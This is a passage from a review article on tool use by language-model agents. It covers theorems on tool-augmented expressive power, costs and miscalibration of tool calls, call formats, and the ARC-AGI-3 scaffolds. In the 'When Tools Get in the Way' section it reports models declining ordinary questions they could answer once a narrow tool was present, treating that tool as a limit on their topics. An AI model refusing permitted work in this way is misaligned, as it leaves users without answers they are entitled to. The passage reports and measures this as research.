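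The proof supports the claim that every token budget has some problem size beyond which the bare model can't write out the algorithm. The printed theorem reverses the order, so that a single problem size is too large for every budget. That can't be right, because 100 million tokens is enough for the ten million cases above. The theorem therefore doesn't identify any task that bare models will never manage, and the problem size they can handle increases as context windows grow.

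The theorem also compares the strategies available to a model, not the answers it can reach. If the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to ten million, a bare model can't write out the additions, but it can use the schoolbook formula n(n + 1)/2 and reach 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. So although the theorem is claimed to hold for "any non-trivial algorithmic problem class", bare models fail only on the large problems that have no shortcut or whose shortcut they don't find.

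Counting only tokens also overstates the program's advantage in two ways. First, it ignores running time. A few lines of Python can try every setting of 100 on/off switches, but at a billion settings per second the run would take some forty trillion years. Second, the token count depends on where the data are stored. Lin and Xu give the example of a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, which takes only a few tokens of code to solve. That is true if the million coefficients are in a file, but if they are in the question, they use up the token budget of both the agent and the bare model.

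*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether code helps because it is a tidier way to write down a procedure or because an interpreter runs it. The study used 40 kinds of algorithmic task, including arithmetic, sorting and graph problems, and six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models got 17.21% of answers right when they reasoned in ordinary language and 17.37% when they wrote a Python program and traced through it themselves, which is no real difference. When an interpreter ran the same programs, 48.84% of answers were right. Code therefore helped only when something outside the model carried out the steps, as the token-budget argument would predict. The gap between the interpreter and the models' own reasoning also widened as the problems got harder.

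### The mathematics experiments

Lin and Xu tested their theory on Qwen3-8B, a small model. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems, with access to a Python interpreter, and they describe training a text-only version by the same method. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition for school students with 30 problems a year, and from the Omni-MATH collection, from which they took 512 of the hardest problems, chosen so that a program could grade them.

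Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. If a tool only made the model more dependable on problems it could already solve, the model without the tool should catch up in pass@k given enough attempts.

| Benchmark | Text, 1 attempt | With Python, 1 attempt | Text, 256 attempts | With Python, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
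| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

The text model didn't catch up with the agent. On the two AIME exams, the gap after 256 attempts was two and three problems respectively, which is weak evidence. The Omni-MATH result is stronger. The agent solved 420 problems and the text model solved 350. The agent solved 79 problems that the text model never did (15.4% of the set) and missed 9 that the text model solved (1.8%).

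One would expect a Python interpreter to help with computation-heavy problems. To see whether it helped elsewhere, Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how far a standard algorithm would solve each problem, from 1 (purely abstract) to 5 (a textbook programming exercise). Even among problems rated 2.5 or below, the agent led by about nine percentage points after 256 attempts.

Their sample solutions suggest how that could happen. One problem is to count the pairs (m, n), with m and n up to 100, for which a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of length b can be inscribed in a circle of radius a + b. The model first worked in text and reduced the geometry to a single equation, m·arcsin(x/2) + n·arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π, where x is a/(a + b). It then wrote a short program that checked each of the 10,000 pairs for a solution and counted 940. It needed Python for this second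 step, since no text answer could have worked through 10,000 equations. In another solution, the model used the interpreter to try particular numbers while it was still looking for a proof.

The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. Lin and Xu describe training both models, but in the pass@k comparison they label the agent "RL trained" and the text model just "Qwen3 8B". If that text model had no such training, some of the gap is due to training and not to Python. *AgentMath* (2025) compares text and code versions of a different system, both trained with reinforcement learning. The text version scored 68.7% on AIME 2024 and 57.5% on AIME 2025, and the code version scored 76.2% and 67.5%. Those gaps are 7.5 and 10 points, compared with the 15 and 17 that Lin and Xu found on a single attempt. The text version also trained for longer, 1,600 steps to 440. Its answers averaged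 more than 31,000 tokens, nearly twice Lin and Xu's cap, so the cap may also have cut off some of their text model's solutions.

The agent scored higher in both tests, and GPT-5's FrontierMath scores showed the same advantage earlier with a far stronger model. These results don't test the theorems, which can only be proved or disproved mathematically. But the experiments show that problems like those the theorems describe, with too many steps to write out, are common enough in competition mathematics to affect scores.

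### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

The random oracle helps because it has information, and the interpreter helps because it takes steps outside the context window. A tool can also give a model somewhere to write. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates this third contribution by analysing tools that have no outside information and whose replies depend only on the input and the commands they receive.

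Zubić and colleagues study recurrent models, which read text one symbol at a time and carry forward an internal state of fixed size. A state of B bits can take at most 2ᴮ values, so such a model is a finite-state machine. These machines can recognise only patterns that need a fixed amount of memory, however long the input. They can check whether a string of any length contains an even number of 1s, which takes one bit of memory, but not whether two strings of any length are identical, which requires storing the whole first string.

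Zubić and colleagues prove that when a model and its tool both have finite memory, the tool adds almost nothing, because one can always build a slightly larger model that keeps the tool's memory inside its own state. If the tool has |M| possible memory states, this takes log₂|M| extra bits plus a small constant. Replacing a tool that keeps one running bit, for example, takes about one extra bit.

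The proof requires the tool to have a small memory, accept a fixed list of commands, give a fixed list of replies and read the input with finite memory. Without the other conditions, even a one-bit tool could store, before the first command arrives, the answer to a question that no computer program can settle. Any claim about what a tool adds therefore has to specify its interface.

A tool can be as simple as a paper tape of unlimited length, divided into cells, that accepts only commands to read a cell, write in it, and move one cell left or right. Zubić and colleagues prove that a small fixed model with this tape can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical description of a general-purpose computer. The model's state records only which step of the imitated machine's rules it has reached. The model reads the current cell, finds the rule that applies, writes the new symbol, moves,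 and repeats. With the tape, the model is therefore Turing complete, which means that it can compute anything a computer can, given enough time and tape.

Checking whether two strings match shows the size of the difference. A model without a tool that reads two n-bit strings in turn must be in a different state after each possible first string. If two different strings u and u′ left it in the same state, it would give the same reply to "u, then u" and "u′, then u", and one of those replies would be wrong. It therefore needs at least 2ⁿ states, which is over a million for 20-bit strings. With the tape, one small model can compare strings of any length by marking off matching bits one pair at a time.

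Zubić and colleagues count only the memory that changes as the model runs. By this measure, a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display adds almost nothing because its memory is finite, while a notepad with unlimited space gives the model the full power of a computer. But a model without the calculator would need the rules for all its sums built into its fixed parameters, and the theorem doesn't account for how many parameters that would take. It also sets no limit on how many tool calls the model may need to imitate a computer.

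### What carries over to transformers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, not recurrent models. For each new token, a transformer can look back at everything in its context window. Zubić and colleagues leave this design to future work. Cui, Wei and He (2026) address it in *Position*, where they object that most proofs that transformers are Turing complete let the context window or the numerical precision grow with the input. Such a proof requires a different model for each input length, whereas people use one model with one window. Cui and colleagues argue that the power of a system with a fixed model depends mainly on what the scaffold does once the text no longer fits in the window.

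If the scaffold replaces old text with a summary, as in compaction, the system is again a finite-state machine. It can't, for instance, check whether x + y = z for binary numbers of unlimited length. A scaffold can instead keep the full text in a queue and show the model the front of it. At each step, it drops one token from the front and adds the model's new token at the back. The system then has the power of a computer whose memory is proportional to the length of the input, even if the model sees just two tokens at a time. If the model can read and write external memory, the system becomes Turing complete. Coding agents such as Codex use compaction, but they can also save files and read them back, so the finite-state limit needn't apply to the agent as a whole.

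These limits apply to inputs of unbounded length, and real systems can be very far from reaching them. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 200,000 can hold 10 to the power of one million different texts in its window. By the counting argument above, a system that carries forward only a summary is certain to fail at comparing strings only when they are longer than about 3.3 million bits. Real models make mistakes on much shorter strings, for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

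Cui and colleagues also note that if the scaffold can run Python, the system is Turing complete whatever the model is. Python is already Turing complete, so the system would meet the definition even if the model wrote nonsense, and meeting it is little evidence of the model's ability. All of these theorems describe the model and its tools together, so someone who credits the tool rather than the model can accept them.

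A result with much weaker tools shows more about what the model contributes. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a single transformer with fixed precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even when it is allowed to write out its working. In very long texts, the signals that mark each token's position start to repeat, and rounding can turn small but necessary numbers into zero. They also prove that transformers of the same kind, running in a loop with a memory and a few simple editing tools, can simulate any Turing machine.

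They then tried such a loop on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. The model picked the operator to work on next. The scaffold pulled out that operator and the two numbers beside it, and the model calculated the result. The scaffold put the result back into the expression, and the loop continued until a single number was left. No tool did any arithmetic or gave the model feedback on whether it was right.

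On expressions with 30 operators, the loop beat a single answer from the same model by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions it sometimes did no better, or did worse, because each extra step is another chance for error. Across all the expressions, GLM-4.5-Air's score rose from 72.9% to 83.4%. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, while failures such as badly formatted or cut-off output rose from 11 to 90. So a scaffold that only does bookkeeping can make an agent more capable than the model alone, but it also adds new ways to fail.

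### From what an agent could do to what it does

All of these theorems are about what is possible. Qiao and colleagues choose the weights of a suitable pair of transformers for each Turing machine, but they don't show that training would find those weights. Zubić and colleagues say that their results don't cover learning, noisy tools or delay. Lin and Xu's random-oracle proof assumes an agent that already has a fair chance of calling the oracle with the right input.

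Real agents often fall short of what tools make possible in theory. In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, more than half the answers were wrong even when Python ran the code. Calling a tool more often doesn't guarantee better results. In a further experiment, Lin and Xu changed the training to encourage their agent to use Python sooner. On AIME 2025, its first call came about 1,000 tokens into the answer instead of about 4,000, and its average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but its accuracy stayed the same.

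The other doubtful step is the assumption that an agent can do whatever the bare model can by not using the tool. Lin and Xu prove this for the exact support, which includes any solution with probability above zero, but their theorem is about the empirical support, which includes only solutions whose probability reaches a threshold ε. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the bare model writes a certain solution with probability 0.012. If the agent calls Python in half its attempts and otherwise writes as before, the probability of that text solution falls to 0.006, below the threshold. The agent may or may not reach the same answer through Python.

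The step holds if we compare the best that each system could do under any policy, since an agent with a tool could choose never to call it. But then the theorem no longer describes any particular trained agent. A developer who adds a tool to an existing model would also need the model's text to stay the same whenever it doesn't call the tool. But the tool's declaration sits in the context window, so the model reads a different input from the start. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* that Qwen3 models scored lower when they had a Python tool that they almost never called.

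## What it costs a model to have and call tools

An agent can in principle ignore its tools, but the Qwen3 models, like some others, did worse with a tool they hardly used. When a tool they don't need is present, some models fail most of the questions they could answer without it.

### Tools that a question doesn't need

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subject areas and gave each area one tool, such as one that looks up current weather. In each pair, one question needs the tool ("What is the current weather in Paris?") and the other doesn't ("Which atmospheric layer contains most weather?"). They asked six models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta the questions that don't need the tool, first without it and then with it available, and didn't tell the models whether to use it.

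Without a tool, the models answered 98.2% of these questions correctly. With the unneeded tool, they answered 63.5% correctly.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool present | Called the tool | Correct, tool present and extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
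| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

Needless calls may explain much of Llama's loss, since it called the tool on three questions in four, but they can't explain why Flash-Lite lost 76 points, since it called the tool on only 7.8% of questions. Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, which measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues conclude that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may talk about. The results by subject fit this explanation, since the models did worst where the tool's job was closest to the question, such as finding an indefinite integral when the tool computed definite ones.

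If that explanation is right, telling the models that the tool sets no such limit should bring the correct answers back. Paturi and colleagues added a four-sentence instruction telling the models that tools are optional, that having one doesn't limit their general knowledge, and that they should answer directly if the tool doesn't suit the question. Averaged over the six models, correct answers rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss. The instruction contains no facts about weather or integrals, so the models must already have been able to give those answers.

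The instruction had mixed effects on the questions that did need the tool. GPT-OSS 20B went from calling the tool on 94.4% of them to 72.4%, and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. But Llama's rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, so the instruction helped Llama with both kinds of question.

Showing the model a successful call first was less dependable. Here, each model used the tool for the question that needed it and then, in the same conversation, got the question that didn't. Adding the tool had turned 1,056 correct answers wrong. After the successful call, 410 of these were correct again, but 232 answers that had stayed correct when the tool was added were now wrong.

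Each model answered each question only once per condition, and another Gemini model graded the answers, but losses of 34 to 76 points are too large for either to explain. GPT-OSS 20B, one of two models that lost almost nothing, is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, so the effect probably comes from how developers trained particular models, not from tools as such. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

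### The tool-use tax

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when models do use their tools. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with a calculator as the only tool. They also used HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several passages, with tools for searching and reading the text. They added distracting sentences to many of the questions. For example, a problem asking how many clips Natalia sold in April and May might also mention that Marcus sold clips last summer.

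Each model took the same test under seven conditions. Four of them form a chain in which each step adds one thing:

1. The bare model reasons in ordinary text.
2. The model gets a prompt in the style used for tool calling, but no tool.
3. The model can call tools, but every call returns a useless placeholder.
4. The tools work.

The other three conditions each change one feature of the complete agent. In one, the tool returns the correct final answer regardless of the model's query. Another removes the distracting sentences, and the last limits the model to one round of calls.

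Zhang and colleagues call the change in accuracy from condition 1 to condition 2 the formatting cost, the change from 2 to 3 the protocol cost, and the change from 3 to 4 the execution gain. These add up to the whole difference between the agent and the bare model:

full-tool accuracy − plain reasoning accuracy = formatting cost + protocol cost + execution gain

On GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.72%, 86.76%, 48.84% and 76.60% in the four conditions. Formatting therefore lowered accuracy by 3.96 points and the calling protocol lowered it by another 37.92, while executing the tool raised it by 27.76. Overall, the model scored 14.12 points lower with a calculator than without one. Qwen3-32B lost 15.64 points and Qwen3-4B lost 33.36. Zhang and colleagues call the accuracy lost to the calling protocol the "tool-use tax", and for all three models it was larger than the gain from executing the tool.

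The sum is correct whatever the experiment finds, because the two middle scores cancel out. The split between protocol cost and execution gain is less reliable because it depends on the placeholder in condition 3. A model that sends its arithmetic to a calculator and gets nothing useful back may well fail the question, but an agent with a working calculator doesn't have that problem. A more misleading placeholder would probably have increased the measured protocol cost and execution gain by the same amount. Comparing condition 2 directly with condition 4 avoids the problem. In that comparison, a working calculator lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 10.16 points, on top of the 3.96 lost to formatting.

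Many of these points were lost because the models didn't finish the arithmetic. In 297 of its 585 wrong answers, GPT-4.1-mini made too few successful calculator calls to finish the calculation. Qwen3-32B averaged 1.05 calls per question, although word problems of this kind usually take several steps. The models also had trouble using the results they got. When the calculator returned the correct final answer every time, GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 82.24%, so on more than one question in six it either didn't make the call or didn't pass on the answer.

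Zhang and colleagues also asked how often the calculator did something the model couldn't do alone. They took the questions that a model got right with working tools and wrong with the placeholder, and measured the share that the bare model also got right, which they call the capability overlap. For GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K, the bare model solved 744 of 780 such questions, an overlap of 95.4%. The calculator was therefore essential for only 36 questions out of 2,500. Most of the execution gain came from questions that the model could solve without tools but got wrong with the placeholder.

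On HotPotQA, the overlap for GPT-4.1-mini was 56.1%, and the model lost only 0.62 points overall. Looking up a passage can supply a fact the model lacks, whereas a calculator adds little if the model can already do the arithmetic.

The paper's own figures don't support its description of the agents' losses as a weakness that appears when questions contain distractions. On the original GSM8K questions, which had no added sentences, GPT-4.1-mini fell 17.8 points, from 93.2% to 75.4%. That is more than its average loss across all versions of the questions.

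The models are small or older, and they already solved 85% to 91% of these word problems without a calculator, so it could correct few of their answers and disrupt many. On the harder competition problems in Lin and Xu's experiments, Qwen3-8B, from the same series as two of these models, did much better with Python. The result is therefore good evidence that an unnecessary tool can hurt performance, but not that tools usually do.

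Some of the loss can be recovered without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect when an agent was about to answer too early and make it take another step. Combined with a prompt telling the agent to check its work, the classifier recovered 76% of Qwen3-4B's loss on GSM8K, but only 5% of GPT-4.1-mini's.

### Calling too often and too rarely

If tools hurt on easy questions and help on hard ones, a good agent should call them only when it needs to. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with and without tools on GSM8K. They gave each model eight attempts at every question without tools, and labelled a question simple for that model if at least half the attempts succeeded. With tools, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 95.0% on its simple questions and rose from 11.2% to 17.0% on the rest. Gemini 3 Pro's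 fell from 98.0% to 86.5% on its simple questions and rose from 11.9% to 62.9% on the rest.

Part of this pattern would appear even if the tools did nothing. Some questions land in the hard group partly through bad luck, and the model will tend to do better on them on the next attempt, while it will tend to do worse on lucky questions in the simple group. This effect is probably too small to explain a 51-point rise, but it could explain some of GPT-5.2's smaller changes.

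The models also didn't call tools much more often when they needed them. The six models that Zeng and colleagues accessed through the developers' APIs averaged 0.53 calls per simple question and 0.58 per hard one. GPT-5.2 was unusual in calling tools rarely, averaging 0.10 and 0.20.

Zeng and colleagues trace some of this overuse to training. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for a correct final answer and ignores how it got there, so an unnecessary call costs the model nothing. They found that the number of calling rounds grew by 65% as training went on. When they changed the reward to take account of the number of calls, a 7-billion-parameter model made 66.7% fewer calls and a 32-billion-parameter model 60.7% fewer, with no loss of accuracy. (Parameters are another name for a model's weights, and their number is a rough measure of its size.)

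Agents also fail to call tools they need. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, defined need separately for each model, since a small model may get wrong a sum that a large one finds easy. By their definition, a model needs a tool for a question if it gets the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without one. They gave four small models a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions, and checked whether each model called the tool when it needed it.

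Models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did need on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions, depending on the model, and on 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. The type of error varied by model and task. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made unneeded calls on 38.2% of questions and missed needed ones on 3.5%, while Llama 3.2 3B missed needed calls on 39.0%. On the factual questions, Qwen3-8B missed needed calls more often than it made unneeded ones. The strict definition of need inflates these rates. If a model answers a question correctly nine times in ten and then answers it without a calculator, that counts as an error, though the answer is probably right.

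Cheng and colleagues then looked at the models' hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads a question and uses to produce the next token. They trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on these numbers. One predicted whether the question needed a tool, and the other predicted whether the model would call one. Each probe picks out a direction in the space of hidden states. In the last layers, just before the model begins its reply, the two directions were almost perpendicular, so moving a hidden state towards "needs a tool" barely moved it towards "calls a tool".

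Cheng and colleagues also followed individual questions through the two stages. In most of the mismatches, the probe for need gave the correct answer and the model then did the opposite, which they call the "knowing-doing gap".

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found the same split in six models with up to 70 billion parameters, on 18 kinds of task at three levels of difficulty. Their probes predicted whether a task needed a tool with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random task that needs a tool above a random task that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' actual calls tracked need much less closely. For example, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

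A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain information that correlates with needing a tool, but not that the model knows it needs one, because the model may not use that information. In arithmetic, longer numbers make a question harder and are plainly visible in its text, so a probe may simply have learned to detect long sums. Cheng and colleagues' probe did less well on the factual questions, where the wording gives fewer clues to the difficulty.

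The signal is still useful because software can act on it. Cheng and colleagues forced a tool call when the probe predicted that the model needed one and blocked calls otherwise. This reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatches on new arithmetic questions from 41.6% to 9.4%, but on factual questions only from 30.5% to 19.9%. In a milder method from Sun and colleagues, the scaffold starts the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool" and lets the model continue. This cut calls by 38% and reduced accuracy by 1.7%.

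Ordinary instructions reduced calls less selectively. When Sun and colleagues told models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly, the models dropped both needed and unneeded calls. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, saving one call per task lowered accuracy by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 points on hard ones. Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped some but hurt others. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described the call it was going to make and then didn't write one in a usable form.

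Even if a model could judge perfectly when it needed help, it wouldn't always know when to call a tool, because the tool may not help. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to describe 500 subjects taken from real chat logs, with web search as the tool, and scored the accuracy of the descriptions from 0 to 1. GPT-OSS-120B needed help with 350 of the descriptions. Searching improved 44% of those but worsened 32% of the 150 that were already good. Mistral 3.1 24B never searched and scored 0.70, but it would have scored 0.83 if it had always searched.

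GPT-5.5, the strongest model in that test, scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it always searched. When it chose for itself, it searched on 32% of the subjects and scored 0.85. Searching only where it helped would have raised the score to 0.94. This is an upper limit because Wu and colleagues took the better of the two results for each subject after seeing both, so it includes any lucky answers. Their probes predicted whether a model needed help better than most of the models' own statements did, but couldn't reliably predict whether a search would be useful, which depends partly on what the search returns.

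### JSON, plain language or code

Even when an agent correctly chooses to call a tool, it still has to write the call. Most systems require the call to be in JSON, and writing JSON may itself interfere with reasoning. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models hard mathematics problems and made them write their whole solution in JSON, with separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step and the answer.

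Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same in ordinary text (89.3%) and in JSON (88.7%). Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%. A long prompt that asked for the same content in prose lowered Haiku's score by only eight points, so the JSON format caused most of the drop. Much of Haiku's loss came from running out of tokens before finishing, but GPT-4o-mini's loss remained when Fan quadrupled its token limit. In a separate run, letting Haiku reason in ordinary text and then convert the result to JSON raised its score from 54.3% to 82.0%.

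Fan's explanation is that formatting competes with reasoning, and only models with spare capacity can do both at once. This fits the results, but the study has no separate measure of spare capacity. Sonnet and Haiku scored almost the same in ordinary text, so those scores could not have been used to predict that one would lose 36 points and the other none. Stronger models may also have less spare capacity on harder problems. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on AIME competition problems, a difference of seven questions out of 133.

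These tests put far more into the JSON than most tool calls do. A call to `get_weather` needs only a city and a unit, and the model can reason in ordinary text before writing it. In the test closest to a real tool call, Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer through a tool. The model wrote only the arguments, with no working beforehand, and its score fell from 60% to 10%. When the tool was optional, the model usually skipped it and scored 57%. A milder form of the same problem may explain why models in the GSM8K experiment often stopped after a single calculator call.

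One alternative drops JSON altogether. In *Natural Language Tools* (2025), a model writes YES or NO beside each tool in a list, and ordinary software reads the replies. Reported accuracy in choosing tools rose from 69.1% with structured calls to 87.5% with this method. In *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, Somma, Plante and Premji (2026) repeated the experiment with 14 models and found a smaller gain, from 47.4% to 62.3%.

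The gain depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 scored nearly the same with natural language (81.9%) and JSON (80.3%). Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which the data are incomplete, scored 48.3% with natural language and 82.1% with JSON. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 61.9% with natural language and 18.8% with JSON. Somma and colleagues suggest that this low JSON score may come from the way their software connected to the model.

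Two models that almost never produced a usable JSON call, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-VL, account for 627 of the 755 errors with structured calls. The average gain over the other twelve models is about 8.5 points, or about 5 if Claude Sonnet 4 is also excluded. The natural-language prompt also includes instructions to write down the model's thinking and consider every tool in turn, so the benefit may come from these steps as much as from avoiding JSON. The method works for choosing "Past Purchases" from a list, but the tools in both studies take no arguments, so neither study tested whether it could pass a city and a unit to a weather service.

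Models can also write tool calls as code. The scaffold presents each tool as a Python function, and the model writes a short script that can call several of them. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with JSON calls for 14 models on 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a widely used test of whether models write the right calls with the right arguments. The table shows the average and the results for some of the models.

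| Model | JSON calls | Calls written as code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 85.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| Average of all 14 models | 78.6% | 77.0% |

Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models, but the other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, pulled its average slightly below JSON's. In longer scripts, these three wrote the characters `\n` instead of starting a new line, and the scripts crashed. Without them, code's average is about four points higher than JSON's. Patel and colleagues attribute the difference to model generation, but GPT-5.4-mini, released in 2026, had the fault, and the older, smaller GPT-5-nano didn't. Whether code helps therefore depends on specific skills that a developer may not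 have trained into a model.

GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most from using code instead of JSON, but partly because its JSON score was so low. It scored 82.8% with code, about the same as GPT-4o with JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest in both formats, with 87.7% in code and 86.4% in JSON.

The tools in this test only returned the arguments they received, so the scores measure how well models write calls, not how well they complete tasks. This matters most for chained calls, where one result feeds into the next. One task asks for the circumference of a circle of radius 7 and then the perimeter of a square with that length as its side. The circumference tool returned only the radius, so with JSON the model had to work out the 43.98 unaided, but in a script it could write `2 * math.pi * 7` and let Python calculate. With code instead of JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8% to 96.2% on the chained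 tasks, while Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% to 73.1%. With only 52 tasks, each of those scores is uncertain by six to twelve points.

Code has a clearer advantage when a task needs many calls at once, because a script can loop over a list while JSON requires a separate entry for each call. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote every required JSON call when a task needed up to 70, but it never wrote a complete set of 100 in JSON. It made all 100 calls without trouble in code. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all 100 calls in JSON, so not every model has this limit. Scripts can also save time by combining several calls into one round trip.

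Code gave no such advantage when the model had many tools to choose from. With 128 declarations in the context window instead of only the relevant ones, JSON accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average and code accuracy rose by 5.5. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that code is more robust, but code started from a lower score and was still behind with all 128 tools, with about 78% against JSON's 81%. The test set had only 31 tasks.

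GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 are the newest models in these comparisons, and developers have since released stronger ones. The tests of unneeded tools and of the tool-use tax, which found the largest losses, used only models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5.2 lost four points on easy questions, which suggests that the losses had shrunk in stronger models but not disappeared.

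## Keeping information between steps: the ARC-AGI-3 case

In most of the comparisons so far, a model got one question and could make a few calls. Over hundreds of steps, an agent also has to remember what it has learned. The model can't do this alone, because it retains nothing between calls. Suppose an agent learns at step 20 that a test fails because a file is missing. If the scaffold has dropped that message by step 200, the model has to find the cause again. But the scaffold can't keep every message, because the context window would fill up.

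In 2026 this problem became the centre of a public argument about ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It has 135 games, each shown as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what the controls do or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that outside knowledge would help as little as possible. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which "rewinding" leaves behind a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. The player has to plan each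 path so that the ghosts hold switches open.

ARC Prize scores players by how few actions they need. It had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, it ranked the people who completed it by their number of actions and took the upper-median person as the baseline. If that person took h actions and the agent takes a actions, the agent scores (h/a)² for the level, up to a cap of 115%. An agent scores 25% if it takes twice as many actions as the baseline and 1% if it takes ten times as many. Thinking and tool calls don't count as actions. Later levels weigh more, so in a six-level game an agent that finishes only the first level can score at most 1/21 of the total, just under 5%.

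The games fill a context window quickly. One board has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI's models read each cell as roughly one token, so a window of 175,000 tokens holds about 40 boards. Even the shortest games that Fox and colleagues' agents regularly finished took more than 150 actions.

### What each scaffold keeps

ARC Prize's usual scaffold, the Standard harness, gives every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn. The model can therefore leave notes for itself in its reply.

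Current models write private reasoning before they reply, and the Standard harness discards it after every move. Suppose a model reasons privately that the blue block moves only while the red one touches a wall, then replies with only "ACTION3". On the next turn, it can see that it chose ACTION3 but not why. If the model had included the rule in its reply, the rule would still be available. The harness also limits the history to 175,000 characters and drops the oldest messages, including any notes in them, when the history exceeds that limit. OpenAI calls this rolling truncation.

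The other scaffold, the Provider Adapter, uses two features that the model's developer supplies. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation history so the model can use it on later turns. In OpenAI's API, the scaffold only has to pass along the previous response's identifier. The second, compaction, shortens a long history, as Codex also does, and replaces rolling truncation.

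### From under 1% to 99.9%

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50%. Later that spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often noticed what an action did without working out the rule behind it, or mistook the game for one they knew, such as Tetris. They also won levels without learning from them. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never dropped that belief.

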